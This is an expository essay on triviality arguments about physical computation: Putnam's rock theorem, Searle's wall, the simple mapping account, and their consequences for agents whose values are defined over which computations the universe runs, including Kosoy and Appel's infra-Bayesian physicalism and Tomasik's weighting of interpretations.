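# Does Everything Compute Everything? Triviality Arguments and Values Defined over Computations

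## Running a computation, and caring about which ones run

Triviality arguments about computation aim to show that running a computation is so easy that almost everything does it. In the best-known versions, Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) concluded that nearly every physical system, including a rock or a wall, runs nearly every computation. Both were arguing against a theory of mind, and Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* identifies the thesis they threatened as the claim that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. If rocks have every computational structure, that thesis implies that rocks have minds.

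The same arguments bear on a newer idea about values. Some theorists of rational agents have proposed that an agent should rank outcomes by which computations the universe runs in them. On this proposal, a world is better if it runs the computation that makes up a flourishing society, whatever that society is physically made of. This requires a fact about which computations the universe runs, and Putnam and Searle deny that there is an interesting one.

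### Abstract and concrete computation

In mathematics, a computation is an abstract object. A Turing machine, the model Alan Turing described in the 1930s, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions, and the theorems about Turing machines hold whether or not anybody builds one. Similarly, a sorting algorithm takes a certain number of steps on a list of a certain length, but has no weight or location.

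When a laptop sorts a list, voltages rise and fall inside it, and people say that it implements a sorting algorithm ("runs", "instantiates" and "realises" mean the same thing here). The problem of implementation is to explain what must be true of the voltages for the laptop to implement the algorithm. The mathematical theory of computation does not answer this, because it deals only with abstract computations.

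The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* introduces the problem by comparing a calculator with a rock. Only the calculator seems to be a computer, yet it is surprisingly hard to say what the rock lacks. Mathematics describes what both of them do, so that can't be the difference. Scientists also write programs that simulate rivers, ecosystems and planets, but nobody concludes from a good simulation of a river that the river is a computer. An account of implementation has to distinguish systems that carry out a computation from systems that a computation merely describes, or explain why the distinction is an illusion.

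Much of the debate uses a simpler abstract machine than Turing's. A finite-state automaton has a finite number of states and a table that lists which state comes after each one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, takes from Putnam the example of an automaton with two states, A and B, and a table in which B comes after A and A comes after B. Started in A, it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A and so on for as long as it runs. The letters are arbitrary labels.

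That automaton has no inputs. In an automaton with inputs, the next state depends on both the present state and the input. For example, an automaton with the states "even" and "odd" might read a string of 0s and 1s, changing state at every 1 and staying put at every 0. If it starts in "even", it ends in "even" exactly when the string has an even number of 1s, and it can output that answer. A real computer has a finite memory, so in principle one enormous table of states covers everything it can do. Results about finite-state automata are therefore relevant to real computers.

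### The simple mapping account

The oldest answer to the problem of implementation, now called the simple mapping account, goes back to papers Putnam wrote in the 1960s. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if and only if there is a function *f* from the system's physical states to the computation's states that preserves the computation's transitions: whenever the system is in a physical state *p*, and the computation's table has *f*(*p*) followed by some state *s*, the system goes next into a physical state *q* with *f*(*q*) = *s*.

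Physics usually ascribes uncountably many states to a system (a temperature can take any value in a range), while an automaton has only a handful. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, therefore states the account in two steps, making explicit a refinement that is nearly always left tacit. The first step groups the system's microscopic states into types, and the second maps those types to the states of the computation. Neither step restricts which groupings are allowed.

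The account is attractive because it rests on a well-understood mathematical notion, the structure-preserving map, and works in the same way for many models of computation. A calculator, for example, counts as performing addition because some grouping of its voltages tracks the steps of addition.

On the simple mapping account, a rock also implements a computation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. The computation is a NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output fed back in as its next input, so it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. (This is the A and B automaton with new labels.) If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock's states translate to 0, 1, 0, 1 as it warms, so on this account it has implemented the gate.

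Nothing singles out that mapping. A machine that cycles through three states, X, Y, Z and back to X, fits the same four temperatures just as well:

| Temperature of the rock | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | X |
| T+1 | 1 | Y |
| T+2 | 0 | Z |
| T+3 | 1 | X |

Both mappings use only one fact about the rock, which is that its four temperatures differ from one another. This lets each temperature take whatever label the computation requires at that moment. The condition in the account also covers only what the rock actually does that morning, not what it would have done under a cloud. Most of the later replies to Putnam and Searle start from one of these two features.

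### How much computing is going on

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes, and some versions are much stronger than others. Unlimited pancomputationalism is the claim that every physical system, or every sufficiently complex one, implements every computation, or at least a vast number of unrelated ones. Putnam's version of the argument extends the rock example to any finite-state automaton without inputs and outputs. Limited pancomputationalism is the claim that every physical system implements at least one computation, perhaps a few, and that objective properties of the system determine which.

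Unlimited pancomputationalism implies that the rock is already running every program, without anyone having programmed it. This is easy to confuse with a less strange claim, which Turing proved, that there are universal machines that can carry out any algorithm once someone supplies the right program. A modern laptop is one, within the limits of its time and memory.

People arrive at pancomputationalism through different arguments, which differ in how much computation they attribute to things. Searle argued that if a system computes whatever an observer can interpret it as computing, then everything computes, with almost no limit on what. Others hold that a computation is the causal structure of a physical process. Since everything has some causal structure, everything computes something, but a rock and a laptop have different structures and so compute different things. Others argue that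 every physical state carries some information and that processing information-carrying states is computing. Some physicists go further and hold that the universe is fundamentally a computer, for instance a giant grid of cells that update by a fixed rule.

The limited thesis is much less alarming, and several of Putnam's critics, including Chalmers, accept it. It does count both rocks and laptops as computing systems, which blurs a distinction that computer scientists seem to rely on. Its defenders can reply that knowing a thing runs some computation was never informative, and that the interest lies in which computations it runs. A harder problem is that the number of computations each thing runs does not stay small. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that one can model a galaxy with coarse or fine cells, long or short time steps, and any number of formalisms, and that all these models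 reflect objective features of the galaxy. Someone who holds the limited thesis must either accept that the galaxy runs all these computations at once or find a reason to privilege one.

If the unlimited thesis is true and everything implements every computation, then all physical systems compute the same things, in this world and in any possible world remotely like it. Curtis-Trudel gives the case of a laptop that needs a number of steps proportional to *n*² to sort a list of *n* items. The natural explanation is that it runs selection sort, and that it would have needed only about *n* log *n* steps if it had run mergesort. But under the unlimited thesis the laptop also runs mergesort, so this explanation fails. Curtis-Trudel thinks the thesis can be made harmless by tying each claim about what a system computes to a particular way of regarding it, but he agrees that without some such repair,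 no system could have computed anything other than what it does.

### Why anyone would value computations

One motive for caring about which computations run comes from the philosophy of mind. The same computation can run in gears, relays, transistors or magnetic cores, provided the parts are suitably organised. If Chalmers is right that every implementation of certain computations has a mind, then minds can also exist in different materials. Someone who cares about minds then has a reason to care about the computation and treat the material as incidental. This reasoning assumes that whatever makes a mind's life good or bad comes with the computation, and someone who thinks that living tissue matters for its own sake will not accept it.

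The other motive, which isn't specific to minds, is that an agent's preferences may refer to things that its best theory no longer contains. Suppose that an agent has preferences about the arrangement of atoms, and then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent that replaces its ontology, its inventory of what the world contains, cannot evaluate outcomes in the new one until it has somehow translated its values. One way to avoid this problem is to define value over the agent's own perceptions, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the agent's theory of physics changes.

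That remedy leaves out things people care about but never observe. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, makes this objection to the standard mathematical model of an agent, which works the same way, in Filan's interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). She cares about a stranger's suffering whether or not she sees the stranger. Values defined over computations seem able to cover such things without depending on a particular theory of physics. What a program does with a given input is a mathematical fact, the same under Newton's physics as under quantum field theory, and a program can represent a distant person or a whole society, including how its members interact. Even a preference for paperclips can be defined this way, by picking a theory of physics in which "paperclip" has a clear definition and valuing the computations that simulate such a physics with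 many paperclips in it.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out that values over computations also share one domain, which makes it trivial to compare different agents' values. When each agent's values are instead defined over its own perceptions, two agents with different senses have values over different things, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to want the same thing.

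The drawback is that a thing and a perfect simulation of it count as equally valuable. Filan asked Kosoy about a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical universe, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy accepted that an agent that cares only about computations can hardly tell the two apart. She said one may find this objectionable, or liberating, because it then stops mattering whether we live in a simulation.

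Part of the translation problem also remains. The agent no longer has to find atoms or paperclips in each new physics, but it must find out which computations that physics implements. The link between its values and the physics now depends entirely on the implementation relation, which Putnam and Searle attacked.

### An agent with a loss over computations

In 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a formal theory built on this choice of values. Its guiding idea is that for a thing to exist means that a certain computation runs somewhere in the universe, in whatever way. The theory uses "run" broadly. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of 7×9, which the universe runs if someone works it out in their head or on a calculator, and also if 63 objects ever lie in a seven-by-nine grid. A formal rule, the bridge transform, converts an agent's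 beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about which computations run. The agent then scores outcomes by those computations and their outputs.

The score is a loss, a number assigned to each outcome. Lower is better, the reverse of a utility. An agent that values experiences like enjoying a bath might assign a loss of 2 if the universe runs the computation of a person enjoying one, and 10 if it does not. An ordinary agent that is unsure what will happen weights each loss by its probability and picks the action with the lowest average loss.

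Kosoy and Appel's agent is more cautious, because it often has no single set of probabilities to use. Economists and decision theorists speak of Knightian uncertainty when someone's beliefs allow a range of probability distributions, with no view about which is likelier. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. One bet costs 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Another costs 6 either way. An agent that assumes even odds expects to lose 5 on the first bet and takes it. An agent with Knightian uncertainty compares the bets by their worst expected loss across the range, which is 7 for the first and 6 for the second, and takes the second. As Kosoy explained to Filan, this caution guarantees that if the truth lies within the range, the agent will do at least as well as the worst case it planned for. Kosoy and Appel's agent is uncertain in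 the same way about mathematics, since it has no time to work out what most programs would output.

Suppose such an agent can leave a machine running that simulates a thriving town, or switch it off to save electricity. The agent's loss is lower if the town's computation runs. But if Putnam and Searle are right, a rock in the yard runs that computation either way, along with the computation of the same town in ruins and every other computation anyone could write down. The agent's choice would then make no difference to which computations run.

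## Putnam's and Searle's arguments that everything computes everything

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam stated and offered a proof of the theorem that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that outside signals can reach, such as a rock, a wall or a brain. Shagrir mentions an earlier version of the argument from the 1970s, which philosophers credit to Ian Hinckfuss. It holds that a bucket of water standing in the sun has the functional organisation of a human being if its states are grouped suitably. Putnam specified exactly how to group the states and argued that this always succeeds.

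Putnam was arguing against functionalism, a theory of mind he had founded. According to functionalism, a mental state such as pain is defined by what causes it, which other states it leads to, and what behaviour results. In the computational version, an automaton's table describes these causal relations.

### The rock between 12:00 and 12:07

The proof uses two premises about physics, both of which Chrisley quotes in full in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*. One is the principle of noncyclical behaviour, which holds that an ordinary open system is in different maximal states at different times. A maximal state is the system's complete physical condition. Putnam argues that natural clocks surround every such system. Signals reach it from the solar system and from decaying atoms, and no shield can keep out gravity, so its state always carries a trace of the time. He offered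 the principle as a truth about ordinary large objects, not as a law of nature. Chalmers rejects the theorem but accepts this premise for the sake of argument. He notes that signals from different sources might cancel out and let a system return to an earlier state, but he thinks the result would be striking even if it covered only systems that never repeat a state.

The principle of continuity is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields have no jumps, except perhaps at a countable set of points. Putnam needs it only for his later claim about causes.

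Putnam's argument can be applied to a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between A and B, starting in A. Putnam divides the period into seven one-minute intervals, which begin at *t*₁ = 12:00, *t*₂ = 12:01 and so on up to *t*₇ = 12:06. The last interval ends at *t*₈ = 12:07. For each interval he defines an interval state *s*ᵢ, the set of all maximal states the rock passes through from *t*ᵢ up to, but not including, *t*ᵢ₊₁. So *s*₁ contains every complete condition of the rock from 12:00 until just before 12:01.

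By the principle of noncyclical behaviour, the rock never returns to an earlier maximal state, so no maximal state belongs to two of these sets. The proof would fail without this. As Chrisley points out, if *s*₂ and *s*₃ shared a member, a rock in that state would be in both A and B at once, and an automaton can only be in one state at a time.

Putnam then groups the odd and the even intervals:

*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

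*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

The rock alternates between *a* and *b* each minute for seven minutes, starting in *a*. If we map *a* to A and *b* to B, the rock goes through the sequence of states the automaton requires.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. We work out which state the automaton would be in at each step, divide the period into as many intervals as there are steps, and put each interval state into the group for the automaton's state at that step. A mapping based only on the rock's temperature would eventually fail, because a rock that warms in the morning sun cools again in the evening and returns to temperatures that already have a label. Putnam avoids this by using the rock's complete condition.

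Putnam uses the clock only to choose which conditions go into the sets *a* and *b*. After that, membership depends on the rock's condition alone. Chalmers calls it a misreading to think that *a* and *b* change their meaning as the minutes pass, so that the rock is in "the same state" at 12:00 and 12:02 only by a trick. Similarly, we might need a calendar to list the coats that someone wore in January, but a coat on that list is still on it in July. If the rock somehow returned at midnight to exactly the condition it had at 12:02:30, it would be in *a* at midnight.

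### Why the transitions count as causal

Passing through the right states in the right order may not be enough to implement a computation. Chrisley gives the example of an animated picture of a Turing machine on a screen. Each image corresponds to a state of the machine, but no image produces the next one, and we would say that the screen depicts a Turing machine but isn't one. Putnam accepted that he had to show that being in state *a* causes the rock to go into state *b*.

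This is difficult because *a* contains conditions from four separate minutes. If all we know is that the rock is in *a*, we can't tell which of those conditions it is in, or what will happen next. Putnam's solution relies on the rock's boundary, the surface where outside signals arrive. According to his lemma, the inside of the rock at one time never fits the boundary at another time.

Suppose we could combine the inside of the rock as it was at 12:02 with the boundary as it was at 12:04. Signals from a natural clock form a kind of image of the clock on the surface and inside the rock. The image on the surface would show 12:04, while the image an arbitrarily small distance below it would show 12:02. The fields that make up these images would be discontinuous all along the surface, at uncountably many points, and the principle of continuity rules that out.

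The boundary at any moment therefore fits only one of the conditions in *a*. Putnam imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in *a* and what state the boundary is in at that moment. From this, the being can work out the rock's maximal state. Given the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later moments, it can also work out everything the rock does next, including its arrival in *b*. Putnam concludes that being in *a* determines the transition to *b*.

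This relation is weaker than most people mean by causing. Putnam said he was using the notion found in mathematical physics, and illustrated it with a man named Smith, whose face twitches at the moment he drops a stone on a glass. Suppose the boundary conditions allow only two histories, one in which Smith twitches and drops the stone, and one in which he does neither. The omniscient being can then predict the breaking of the glass from the twitch as well as from the drop, and the physicist's formalism does not distinguish the two relations.

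A natural objection is that the glass would have broken even if Smith had dropped the stone without twitching. Putnam answered that such claims depend on which unreal situations we choose to consider. When we imagine Smith not twitching, we hold fixed that he releases the stone, and so we imagine boundary or initial conditions quite different from the actual ones. On the usual theory, we choose among these situations by how similar they are to the actual world. Putnam thought that similarity and possible worlds were at least as unclear as the notion of realising a computation, so he would not use them to explain it. How much his theorem establishes therefore depends a good deal on whether he was entitled to the weaker notion of causation.

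### From automata with inputs to behaviourism

The theorem covers only automata without inputs and outputs, and Putnam did not think it extended to all automata that have them. If any condition of the rock's surface may count as an input, we can treat inputs like internal states, and the rock implements these automata too. But we usually mean specific inputs and outputs, such as keystrokes, printed characters or arm movements, and a rock has none of these.

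Putnam proved a more limited result for systems with inputs and outputs. Suppose a system receives the string "111111" at 12:00 and prints "11" at 12:07, as a machine with a certain description would have done. We can divide the time into intervals as before and find physical states of the system that match the machine's internal states at each step. One machine might turn six strokes into two by dividing by three, and another by subtracting four. On Putnam's argument, the system has gone through the internal steps of both. He concluded that realising an automaton amounts to behaving as if one realised it.

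Chalmers shows how much this concedes by comparing two automata that print 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first carries out an exhaustive calculation to find out whether the number is prime. Most people would say that a simple device built to the first design does not test for primes. If Putnam is right, it does, because its outputs match the second automaton's for every input.

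The result is awkward for functionalists because they meant to improve on behaviourism, the view that to have a mind is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists can say that two creatures that behave alike have different minds because different things go on inside them. They can no longer say this if everything that behaves correctly also has the correct internal organisation. Putnam writes that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

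Putnam took the theorem to show that computational functionalism can't be the foundation for a theory of mind, not that rocks think. Shagrir spells out two of the consequences that make functionalism look so bad. First, a person and a rock would differ only in the inputs and outputs they can handle, not in the complexity of what happens inside them. Second, a human brain would realise infinitely many organisations at once, including that of every possible mind, so each of us ought to have all of those minds.

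### Searle's wall

Two years after Putnam's book, Searle reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). In the paper, his presidential address to a division of the American Philosophical Association, he argued against cognitivism, his name for the view that the brain is a digital computer. He had already argued that the mind is not a program in his Chinese Room argument of 1980, which describes someone who follows a program for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. He also accepted that a computer could simulate a brain, as it can simulate the weather. In 1990 he asked what fact about a brain could make it a computer.

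Turing's machines write 0s and 1s, but a home computer contains no literal 0s and 1s, only things we can treat as 0s and 1s, and almost anything can be treated that way. Searle collected examples from writers who welcomed this, including cogs, water pipes, pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine, and an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese. He compared computers with carburettors, which can be brass or steel but must have certain physical effects, and this limits what they can be made of. The definition of a computer requires only an assignment of 0s and 1s, which we can make to any object. So the principle that lets a computation run in many materials seems to let it run in everything.

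Searle's example was the wall behind him. He said it was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as WordStar. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any program that the brain runs.

Searle strengthened the general claim behind the example between his 1990 address and his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In the address, he said that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. This modest claim would be true if every program had a computer to run on. In the book, as quoted in Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?*, he made the claim about *any* sufficiently complex object. This is the version that implies that walls and rocks run every program.

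Searle did not prove that the pattern in the wall exists, but Scheutz describes a construction by the philosopher Jack Copeland that shows it does. First we pick out parts of the wall to stand for the registers of an ordinary computer, the places where it holds the data it is working on. Then we run WordStar on the computer for a number of steps and record what each register contains at each step. Finally, we match each step to an interval of time, and label the state of each chosen part of the wall during that interval with the contents of its register at that step. Under this labelling, the wall goes through the same steps as the computer. Copeland called the general result "Searle's Theorem", although he set it out in order to diagnose what had gone wrong.

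### Syntax and the observer

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out walls running WordStar. Such a definition might require causal relations among the program's states, or a mechanism that people can program and control. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, separates the wall argument from a second one, which Searle considered more fundamental because no tighter definition would affect it.

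The second argument starts from the premise that computation is syntactic, meaning that it manipulates symbols by rules that ignore their meaning. But unlike mass, being a symbol is not a physical property. In one circuit that Searle mentions, 4 volts stands for 1 and 7 volts for 0 only by convention. The voltages are physical, but someone has to decide to treat them as digits. Searle concluded that we assign computational states to a physical system rather than discover them in it. By contrast, hearts pump blood and leaves photosynthesise whether or not anyone describes them that way.

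Searle accepted that the patterns are real. He said we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as the text editor vi, just as we might find natural objects shaped like chairs. But such an object does not function as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one, and in his view a pattern of events is not a computation until someone interprets it as one.

Defenders of cognitivism argued that a computation needs no interpreter at its lowest level. Suppose a computer multiplies six by eight by repeated addition. It adds by converting the numbers to binary and following a simple rule, and at the lowest level it only prints zeros and erases ones. Each level seems to need a less intelligent interpreter than the one above, until the lowest needs none. Searle replied that the lowest level has the same problem as the highest, because the circuit contains zeros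 and ones only for someone who interprets it that way. We do this for the computers we buy, but Searle could find nobody who does it for a brain.

Searle argued that if symbols exist only for an interpreter, they can't cause anything beyond what the circuit causes. This matters because cognitivists hoped to explain thought by finding the brain's programs. He allowed that a person who consciously follows the rules of long division acts as they do partly because of the rules. But a brain process that nobody is conscious of follows no rules in this sense, and saying that it shares a pattern with a program does not explain how it works.

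Searle said that the statement "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, not that it is false. He held that the brain contains only neurobiological processes, which sometimes cause consciousness. Preston explains that Searle meant the Chinese Room to show that computation is not sufficient for a mind, and the new argument to show that it is not necessary either. Searle was a little more guarded in a reply in The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question whether brains are intrinsically computers, but did not say that nobody could.

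### A theorem and a claim about what computation is

Putnam's theorem assumes a definition of implementation that he never wrote down. Chalmers reconstructs it as the simple mapping account plus the requirement that each physical state cause the next. One can resist the theorem by disputing Putnam's physics or his reasoning about causes, or by requiring more of an implementation than this definition does. However, Chalmers also shows that a rock containing something like a clock and a dial would meet some stricter requirements.

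Searle's second argument is about what kind of property computation is, so a better definition of computation may not answer it. Suppose a definition were so strict that only machines built to run WordStar counted as running it. Walls would not count, and Putnam's theorem would not hold for this definition. Searle could still say that those machines run WordStar only because people treat their voltages as symbols.

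One can also answer Searle without refuting Putnam's theorem. Suppose a system runs a computation if and only if a suitable mapping exists. Whether a mapping exists does not depend on whether anyone has thought of it, so computation would not depend on observers. But if Putnam's proof is sound, the rock would then run every automaton that takes no inputs, regardless of observers.

The two arguments would therefore create different problems for the agent deciding whether to switch off its simulated town. If Putnam is right and the simulation takes no inputs, it is a fact that the town's computation still runs afterwards. If Searle is right, there is no fact about whether it still runs until someone interprets something as running it, and the agent would need to know whose interpretations count.

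## What universal implementation would do to a loss function over computations

Putnam and Searle drew conclusions about minds. A conclusion about choice follows from the same thesis if we add a premise about what an agent cares about:

1. The agent's loss depends only on which computations the universe runs.
2. Whatever the agent does, the universe will contain at least one sufficiently complex physical system, such as a rock.
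3. Every sufficiently complex physical system runs every computation.
4. So whatever the agent does, the universe will run every computation (from 2 and 3).
5. So every act open to the agent has the same loss (from 1 and 4).

Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form, though several writers on ethics have come close to parts of it. The numbering, the example of program H below and the division of the threat into three forms are this report's reconstruction. Some of those writers hold values like those in premise 1. Brian Tomasik, who runs the website Reducing Suffering, argues in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that a broad class of minds, including digital ones, deserves concern if they run the right algorithms.

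Suppose an agent can start a program H or do nothing, and no other computer is running H. The agent's loss is 0 if H runs anywhere in the universe and 1 if it doesn't.

| Act | Loss if only the computer can run H | Loss if every rock runs H |
|---|---|---|
| Start H | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 |

If every rock runs H, the agent is indifferent between starting H and not starting it, so any other preference, however weak, will decide what it does. An agent that even slightly minds paying for electricity will never start H.

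The agent loses its preference only if it is certain that every rock runs H. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident. Starting H still has an expected loss of 0, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1, so the agent still prefers to start H. Its confidence about the rocks has cut the stakes to a tenth, however, and an electricity bill worth 0.2 would now be enough to stop it from starting H.

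Premise 3 is stronger than the argument requires. It covers every complex system, but a single rock that runs H whatever the agent does is enough to make the two acts equal. A reply that rescues this agent must therefore rule out every unintended implementation of H.

So far the threat is that the same computations run whatever anyone does. If what runs depends on how someone interprets the physics, the threat is instead that an agent could lower its loss by changing the interpretation. And if the loss counts or weights the instances of a computation, instances in rocks may contribute far more to it than instances in machines that people built.

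### The same computations whatever anyone does

To show that the set of running computations is constant, we need either Putnam's theorem or Searle's claim about his wall, read as a fact about the wall. Putnam's theorem covers only programs without inputs, so it applies to a simulated town only if everything the town needs is in the computer's memory at the start. If the town has to answer letters from outside, the agent still has a reason to keep the computer on.

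Nick Bostrom met a very similar problem in cosmology. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), he asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view "Duplication" and the second "Unification". If the universe is infinite, as he thought the data made quite likely, random physical processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, with probability one, whatever we do. On Unification, nobody could then cause a pain or a pleasure, because every possible experience would occur anyway. Bostrom thinks it far more plausible that we can influence what experiences there are, so he accepts Duplication.

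The distant brains are real brains with the right causal structure, so counting them requires no strange mapping. The same random processes could presumably also produce computers running H. So if the universe is infinite, a loss that depends only on whether H runs somewhere would still be trivial, even with a perfect definition of implementation.

Bruno (2008) called Bostrom's argument "wishful thinking" in a mailing list reply, since an unwelcome consequence does not show that Unification is false. His own reason for thinking ethics survives was that some histories are rarer than others, even if all of them occur. Both men ask how much of an experience occurs instead of whether it occurs. Kosoy and Appel's agent cannot do the same because, as Kosoy told Filan, their theory has no notion of the number of copies.

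Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, reached the problem through waterfalls. A waterfall has so many moving parts that some mapping will match its motion to the states of any brain. asr's *An Ethical Puzzle About Brain Emulation* starts with the torture of a man called John Smith, whose torturers afterwards restore his brain to its earlier state. Small changes then lead through a simulation of his brain to a computer that merely writes random bytes to its memory. asr could find no clean place to draw the line between the torture, which is plainly wrong, and the random bytes, which are plainly harmless. One commenter on the post argued that a waterfall would, by the same reasoning, encode every possible brain at once. Another concluded that if the waterfall argument is right, we probably have to accept Unification. On that view, we would have to be morally neutral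 about every case in the series, including the torture, unless we could still rank outcomes by finding the simplest mapping under which we observe the most good.

A contributor to an earlier thread, *Waterfall Ethics*, gave a shorter argument. If someone simulates a torture by moving sea shells according to rules, everything that happens in the simulation follows from its starting state. It was therefore already a fact before anybody moved a shell, and the person moving the shells only finds out what it was. The contributor thought that anyone who believes minds are computations must say that this no more "creates torture" than saying 2+2=4 creates the number 4. If so, a computation would matter just by being mathematically possible, even if no rock implemented it. Someone with values like the agent's has to deny this and insist that carrying out a computation adds something to its being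 well defined.

Even if every rock runs every computation, a loss function over computations may still vary, because universal implementation settles only which computations run, and Kosoy's losses also depend on their outputs. Let D be the agent's own decision program, which outputs either "start" or "do nothing". A loss of 0 when D outputs "start" and 1 when it outputs "do nothing" distinguishes the two acts, although every rock runs D in either case. This fits how Kosoy's agent chooses, which is to suppose that its own program gives a certain output, keep only the beliefs compatible with that output, and calculate the expected loss.

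Other programs can contain D as a part. If a simulated town has a mayor who decides by running D, the town's fate depends on D's output in every rock that runs the simulation. The agent can therefore still care about being the kind of mayor under whom the town does well. But H contains no copy of D, so its output is the same whatever the agent decides. The two acts could have differed only in whether H runs, and under universal implementation, H runs either way. The agent is no longer sensitive to which computations physical systems carry out, so it has no reason to build a computer for the town or to leave one switched on.

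### Lowering the loss by redescribing the world

Searle's argument that computation depends on an interpreter creates a problem for a loss function over computations, even if walls and rocks compute nothing. The problem arises if even one machine can be interpreted as performing either of two computations with different losses.

Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind* describes a machine that takes in 0001 and 0001 and returns 0010. On the usual reading, it has added 1 and 1 to get 2. If we read the digits from right to left, it has turned 8 and 8 into 4, and if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it has turned 14 and 14 into 13. Besides the choice of what the digits mean, *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* lists the choices of where to draw a boundary around part of the physical world and which inputs and outputs to attend to within it.

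An agent that may choose the interpretation when it calculates its loss can record a loss of 0 without doing anything, by interpreting the nearest wall as running H. Its loss still varies, unlike that of an agent who believes that every rock runs H, but it varies with the interpretation the agent chooses.

An agent can improve its score by reading the wall differently only if the loss leaves the interpretation open. A loss that includes a fixed mapping for every physical system prevents this. But somebody has to pick the mapping, and two agents that both want H to run could pick different ones and disagree about whether it is running, with no further fact to settle the matter. In an online exchange about a similar problem, whether a bag of popcorn contains suffering, Jessica Taylor was fairly relaxed about the possibility that no simple rule determines which computations a physical system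 implements, and that our judgements about this are as complex as human values. On that view, the mapping would probably have to be part of what the agent values.

Tomasik thinks that a system's behaviour can narrow the choice of interpretations. Suppose a learning machine takes an action three times and receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111. It takes the action three more times, receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and from then on avoids it. Read as ordinary binary numbers, the rewards are 3, 6 and 7, followed by 15, 11 and 8, so the machine began avoiding the action after the rewards increased. Under a common convention in which a leading 1 marks a negative number, the later rewards are −1, −5 and −8, and the behaviour makes sense. The ordinary reading is still possible, but it requires a more complicated explanation. The difference matters to an agent that wants to know whether it is pleasing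 the machine or hurting it.

### Counting the instances in rocks

Bostrom's reply to the infinite universe suggests that a loss should count instances. Suppose each running instance of H lowers the agent's loss by 1, and rocks already contain a million instances. Starting H adds one more, so the agent still prefers to start it. A large finite number of unintended instances does not make this agent indifferent, though an infinite number might.

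Universal implementation would change how H compares with other things the agent could do. If a kilogram of gravel contains a million instances of H, then saving a kilogram from destruction counts as much as starting H on a million computers. The agent would therefore work to preserve gravel. If it also counts bad computations, the gravel contains those too. This result requires Putnam's theorem or Searle's wall, and the assumption that an instance in gravel counts about as much as one in a computer.

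Tomasik drops that assumption. He proposes to consider every interpretation of a system at once and to weight them by how plausible they are. If *c*(*p*, *i*) is the computation that a physical system *p* carries out under the interpretation *i*, *V* is the moral value of a computation, and *w* is the weight of an interpretation, then

value of *p* = Σᵢ *V*(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*(*p*, *i*, *c*(*p*, *i*)),

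where the weights for each system add up to 1. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple, if the system goes through the computation's steps reliably, and if it would also have taken the right steps on other inputs. For simplicity, he suggests a weight proportional to 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates a full description of the system into a full description of the computation. An interpretation that needs 1,000 more bits than another gets about 10³⁰¹ times less weight.

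This works well against a rock that supposedly runs a human brain, because the translating program would have to contain the brain's whole organisation. It works less well if H is a short program, since the translator can then ignore the rock and compute H itself, and so never needs to be much longer than H, however long H runs.

Tomasik points out another difficulty, which is that very simple computations get high weights everywhere. For example, any physical process implements a machine that passes once from one state to another and then stops, since we can call everything before a certain moment one state and everything after it the other. He allows that the moral value of such computations may be small enough to make up for this. But he also considers accepting that they outweigh everything else in ethics, since they occur throughout physics and human beings are exceedingly rare. In that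 case, simple computations would outweigh the intended instances of H, even though H in rocks would not.

He also tried treating the weights as probabilities, asking which computation most plausibly generated the system's behaviour. An interpretation then gets more weight for predicting the details as well as for being simple. But given enough data, the best interpretation may just be the laws of physics, in which case the agent learns nothing about H from the weights.

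### Accepting the conclusion

Tomasik does not think there is a fact about which computations a system runs, so on his view the weights cannot get it wrong. Any large block of matter contains the shape of a table if we carve it out in imagination, but nobody concludes that being a table has nothing to do with shape. We call something a table when that is a natural way to see it, and he thinks we should treat algorithms the same way. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), he accepts that all physical processes are computations and that his view amounts to a kind of panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is everywhere. But he adds that different computations may have very different kinds of consciousness. An agent who agreed with him could still prefer some arrangements of matter to others.

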